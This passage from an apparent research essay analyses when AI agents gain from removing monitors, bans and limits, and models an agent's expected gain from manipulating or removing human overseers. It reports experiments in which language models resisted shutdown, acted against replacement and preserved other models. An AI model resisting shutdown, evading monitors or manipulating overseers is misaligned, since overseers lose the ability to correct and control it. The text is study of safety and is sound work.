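The other 118 are possible goals. An agent might like or dislike being certain, and its reward would then attach to beliefs themselves. But a "most reward functions" result over beliefs would mainly count agents of this kind, while the question about monitoring concerns agents with goals in the world.

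The modeller can fix this by shuffling the rewards of the underlying states and then recalculating the reward of each belief. The swapping argument still works because visits to the underlying states still determine a plan's value, so the modeller can check for copies as before. Any relabelling must move the "watched" and "unwatched" versions of a place together, since the agent can't choose which of them it enters.

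The check succeeds for some choices. An agent that can settle in either of two permitted rooms, or switch itself off, is certain to get the result it chooses, whether or not anyone is watching. Its options other than shutdown contain a copy of shutdown, so keeping running is best for most reward functions.

The check fails for the forbidden state. If the agent assigns probability b to a monitor that notices a fraction d of violations, an attempt leads to the forbidden state with probability 1 − bd and to shutdown with probability bd. A visible alarm creates the same kind of gamble with a different detection rate, and no relabelling can turn a permitted state reached with certainty into that gamble. Hiding the monitor therefore adds no new obstacle, since the chance of detection was already the obstacle when the agent could see the alarm.

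Over a long run, an agent that keeps receiving evidence can pass through infinitely many different beliefs and base its plans on all of them. The 2021 proofs assume finitely many states, so they would need extending to cover such an agent. Turner and Tadepalli partly address this by attaching rewards to observations, but a goal about observations differs from a goal about the world. An agent that wants to see no warning on its screen can achieve this by covering the screen.

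## What can be concluded about safeguards that do not fit

Many of the safeguards examined fall outside the power-seeking theorems. A filter that the agent could later remove, a grant that the approver may withdraw and an alarm that can fail to go off each violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. A simpler result still applies to many of these safeguards. It considers one reward function at a time, so it doesn't require counting goals or relabeling states.

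### The value of lifting a restriction

Take an agent with a fixed reward function and compare its prospects with and without a restriction. Assume that the restriction only removes policies, so that every remaining policy has the same consequences in both cases, and that the agent's reward ignores the restriction itself. The proof then takes two lines:

1. Every policy open to the restricted agent is also open to the unrestricted one and earns the same reward, so the best value without the restriction is at least as high as the best value with it.
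2. The two values are equal exactly when some policy that is best without the restriction remains open under it.

Lifting the restriction therefore never lowers the best attainable value, and it raises that value exactly when every optimum without the restriction uses something the restriction blocks. The increase in the best attainable value is the *value of lifting the restriction* for that agent. In the ten-room example, it is the amount by which room 10's reward exceeds the highest reward among the other nine rooms, or zero if another room's reward is at least as high.

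The proof holds at any discount rate, even with overlapping end states or irregular probabilities. It also extends to safeguards that change what an action leads to, as long as the agent could produce every safeguarded visit distribution without the safeguard. For example, an agent that can switch itself off can do this when the safeguard is an alarm. The proof fails when a safeguard supplies something the agent can't supply for itself, such as an approver's knowledge. It also leaves out any drawback or risk of removing the safeguard, which the agent must weigh against the value of removing it.

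Whenever lifting a restriction adds a new lottery over outcomes, some possible agent gains from it. The proof in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* relies on the geometry of convex sets, which are sets without dents or holes. An agent that can randomise can produce any mixture of its lotteries, so the lotteries open to it form a convex set. For any lottery outside such a set, some utility function ranks it above everything inside. If the gap in expected utility is δ, changing every outcome's utility by less than δ/2 can't reverse the ranking, so agents with similar goals gain too. In the case of the rule about room 10, the gap is 1 for an agent that assigns 1 to room 10 and 0 to the other rooms, so every agent that values room 10 above 1/2 and all the other rooms below 1/2 gains from lifting the rule.

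The value of lifting one safeguard also depends on which others are in force. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step in a lobby and would get 1 per step in an archive, and moving between them does not lower its reward in the long run.

| Arrangement | Lift one lock | Lift both |
|---|---|---|
| Two locks on the only door | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two doors with one lock each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first arrangement, an engineer who assesses the locks separately finds that the agent has no reason to remove either one alone, although it would gain 0.4 from removing both. Developers often run several safeguards at once, so they need to calculate what the agent would gain from removing combinations of safeguards as well as single ones.

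### The price of a limit

An agent that can't abolish a limit may still be able to loosen it. The theory of constrained MDPs, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook, measures what a small loosening is worth. A constrained MDP adds a second quantity that the agent uses up, such as money or calls to other software, and limits how much it may use on average. The agent then solves this problem:

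**Maximise Σ x(s)R(s), subject to Σ x(s)c(s) ≤ B**

Here x(s) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s, R(s) is the reward there, c(s) is the amount used per step there, and B is the limit. The *price* of the limit is the rate at which the best average reward rises as B rises.

Suppose a robot can divide its time among a hall, a workshop and a laboratory. Each step, it earns 0.5 and uses nothing in the hall, earns 0.8 and uses half a unit in the workshop, or earns 1 and uses a whole unit in the laboratory.

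| Limit per step | How the robot divides its time | Average reward | Price | Value of abolishing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Half hall, half workshop | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | Half workshop, half laboratory | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 or more | All laboratory | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At a limit of 0.25 units per step, an extra 0.1 units per step is worth 0.06 to the robot. Extra units are worth less as the limit rises because the robot uses its first units where they gain the most. Multiplying the current value per unit by a large increase in the limit therefore overestimates the benefit. For a rise from 0.25 to 1, this method gives 0.45, but the true value is 0.35. If the robot's best plan leaves part of its allowance unused, extra units are worth nothing.

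A ban on a state fits the same scheme, as a limit of zero on the time spent there. If an agent maximises average reward and room 10 gives more reward than the best open room, banning room 10 lowers the agent's average reward by the difference.

Loosening a limit may be much easier than removing it, so it matters how much reward an agent would gain from a slightly looser limit. An agent that cannot disable its spending cap might still persuade an operator to raise it slightly, and if even a slight rise would bring a large gain, it is worth some effort. These gains are hard to compare between agents, because doubling all of an agent's rewards doubles the gain without changing the agent's behaviour. The useful comparison is between the gain and what the same agent would lose by trying to loosen the limit.

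The limit in the theory also applies to an *average*, so an agent may exceed it in some runs if it stays below it in others. If a cap instead stops every run at the same point, the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent has left before reaching the cap.

### Two inferences that fail

Shutdown rules out nearly every agent's favourite outcome, whereas a narrow ban leaves most favourites open, so treating a restriction as a partial shutdown does not show that most agents will remove it. An agent that assigns 1 to room 10 and 0 to everything else, including being off, loses as much from a ban on room 10 as from shutdown. An agent that values only room 3 loses everything by shutting down and nothing from the ban. The ban is a partial loss only as an average over many agents.

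An agent may have a reason to remove a safeguard even if the theorems don't cover it, because the theorems give only sufficient conditions. In the monitoring example, the agent gained 0.4 from removing a good alarm, even though no relabelling could match the alarm's gamble to a guaranteed outcome.

Neglecting a safeguard can still be dangerous even if only a minority of goals favour removing it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that even a 50:50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. The same reasoning applies to a 10% chance if the harm would be severe.

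### From permuted goals to an actual agent

Predicting whether an agent will remove a safeguard requires judging which goals training is likely to produce. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad considers what a count of permuted goals could add to that judgement. The natural reading is that an agent willing to shut down was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted reward functions. On this reading, if many agents were trained, many of them would avoid shutdown.

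He answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Somebody could have these values swapped, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but barely raises the chance that he commits one.

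In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Language models likewise learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but says this claim is separate from the theorem.

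The best reply is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to think one permutation more likely than another. The argument for concern in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also includes the claims that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed a bad tendency. But Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual agents will be close to random, and he allows that these agents may turn out to be predictably averse to seeking power.

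Not knowing an agent's goals justifies a random draw that favors none of them only to the extent that the evidence favors none, and developers know a good deal about how they trained the agent. A compromise is to apply the count only to the cases where training fails. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that an agent's goals give it no reason to interfere with any safeguard, and treats the remaining 5% as a random draw. The chance that the agent gains from lifting the ban on room 10 is then 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The chance that it gains from avoiding shutdown is 5% of 90%, or 4.5%. A different level of confidence would change both figures, but the second would still be nine times the first because that ratio comes from the count.

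Even the ratio is doubtful if training tends to fail in a particular way. An agent that often earned reward in training by exploiting faults in its environment is more likely than a random agent to want what a filter blocks. A count of permuted goals can therefore understate the danger from a given agent as easily as overstate it, so Thorstad's objection applies in both directions.

### Human override as an expected cost

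*The Veto Variable* treats human override as an expected loss to one agent with one goal, instead of using a counting argument. Let X\* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when that happens. The agent then expects to achieve X\* − vL, so a higher chance of intervention makes it worse off whenever L is positive.

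Under this representation, a safeguard can matter without making any state unreachable, so it is a better fit than lost options for alarms, reviewers and other safeguards that may or may not intervene. It also avoids Thorstad's objection because it concerns the goal the agent actually has.

The loss arises only if the agent's goal requires it to keep running and does not itself depend on human welfare. The agent must also be *settled*, which in the paper's sense means that it expects no useful correction from an override. An agent that is certain of its goal is still not settled if it expects overseers to catch its mistakes. Suppose half of all overrides leave the agent worse off by 0.6, and the other half leave it better off by 0.8 because they catch an error. L is then −0.1, and the agent would do worse without oversight. The two-line proof fails here too, because removing the overseer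 also removes corrections that the agent couldn't have made alone.

Even where the cost is positive, the paper says that its argument establishes "a sign, not a policy". The agent might comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove them. Compliance is the baseline, and the paper values each alternative as

**Net gain = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)**

The attempt succeeds with probability q, and success recovers a loss of Δ. Trying incurs a loss of c and provokes an intervention with probability p. The existing expected loss from override is d = vL, and a provoked intervention causes a loss of d′.

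Suppose people intervene with probability 0.1 and an average loss to the agent of 0.6, so the expected loss d is 0.06. Trying to influence them uses up 0.005, has a 50% chance of recovering 0.04, and leads to a loss of 0.8 if it provokes them. If the chance of provoking them is 5%, the net gain is −0.022 and the agent does better to comply. If the chance is 1%, the net gain is about +0.008 and the agent does better to try to influence them.

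An agent that removes its overseers can also lose whatever they supply. The paper subtracts the value of the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people provide, which can make successful removal worse for the agent than the override. The same may be true of an agent under a spending cap if the operator who sets the cap also pays for its computers.

The paper also argues that giving an agent a benevolent goal does little to protect people's ability to override it. An agent that wants to maximise total human welfare can't gain by destroying humanity, but it might gain by manipulating the few people who can overrule it, because the welfare those few lose barely affects the total. On the paper's assumptions, if manipulation recovered 1% of the goal, the welfare loss would deter the agent only if at least 1% of the population could overrule it. For a population of 8 billion, that is 80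 million people.

This figure depends on the paper's unsupported assumption that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's summed welfare. The argument also fails if the agent treats people's autonomy as a rule it may not break, or counts people's loss of control over their government as a harm to everyone governed. But it shows that an agent could have a reason to weaken a safeguard even if its goals are neither selfish nor random.

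The cost representation works best as an alternative to lost options for shutdown and for changes to the agent's goal, because these interfere with almost any unfinished project. It works less well for narrow restrictions. A permanent ban is like an override that is certain to happen, with v = 1 and L equal to the value of lifting the ban. L is zero for nine-tenths of the robots in the ten-room example, so the cost still depends on the goal. The paper's approach removes the need to know how goals are distributed, but it requires knowing whether the agent is settled, and the paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are.

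### Shutdown experiments on language models

Experiments can avoid some of these uncertainties by observing what trained models do. Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, reported in 2025 that some language models resisted shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad describes the fuller study, published in 2026, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

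OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

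Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter standard, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that shut it down. The table gives the results from 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
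| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and neither model resisted. It concluded that ambiguous instructions explained most of the behaviour. The models had two conflicting orders, and nobody had told them which took priority. Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but considered this test too noisy to detect one.

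Palisade and the DeepMind team disagree less than their results suggest. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a general will to survive. In the DeepMind team's test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own, so some of the difference in rates comes from the wording of the instructions.

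The last row of the table fits the two-line result. If the agent's goal is to finish the task and the task is done, it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. This isn't strong confirmation, since a model that simply obeyed its latest instruction would behave the same way.

The results of an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Most of the models tested still acted against a plan to replace them when they had no assigned goal and had read that the new model shared their priorities. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

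Thorstad thinks the Palisade study provides little evidence that future models would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Thorstad's reasons are that the maths problems involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from a single model. The last point is fair for runs in which the models were instructed to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted most of the time, which matters if operators can't anticipate every situation that calls for one.

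In a more recent study, reported by Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Lost options don't readily explain this behaviour, because another model's shutdown doesn't necessarily remove any of the agent's own options. To explain it that way, the modeller would have to add the other model's survival to the state and assume that the agent's reward depends on it.

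### The same options under different instructions

In Palisade's tests, Grok 4's rate of resistance fell from at least 88% to 2% when the instructions changed. The change didn't affect what the model was able to do, so its reachable states, visit distributions and POWER for any fixed distribution of rewards stayed the same. Lost options therefore can't explain the difference in resistance.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare reward functions and don't imply that an agent has the same one in every conversation. But it does limit their use in prediction. The modeller has to choose among at least three places to represent the instruction.

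An instruction can change the agent's reward, so that it favors continuing to run when the model is told to answer every question, or stopping when the model is told that shutdown comes first.

A request to stop can also change the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent values continuing at 1 if all goes well and at −50 if it causes a disaster, and values shutdown at 0. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, continuing is worth 0.49. If a request to stop raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −1.55, so the agent shuts down even though its goal hasn't changed. A request with no explanation may not raise the estimate much, which is one reason to expect an agent to be more likely to comply when the request is explained.

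Finally, the state can include the instruction, so that finishing a quiz after being told to stop counts as a different outcome from finishing it with permission. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it if he asks. He uses the example against a shutdown theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which assumes that an agent cares about the results of tampering with its off switch but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's wishes won't meet this assumption once somebody has asked it to shut down.

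If the state includes the instruction, the agent's reward may depend on the restriction, and lifting the restriction can then make the agent worse off. A designer can still use the lost options to work out how strongly the agent must care about the instruction. If removing a filter would otherwise gain the agent 0.4 and has no other downside, the agent must value obeying the instruction at more than 0.4 to leave the filter in place. The models in these experiments could gain only the completion of a few maths problems, and an instruction that outweighs this may not be enough when an agent has much more to gain.
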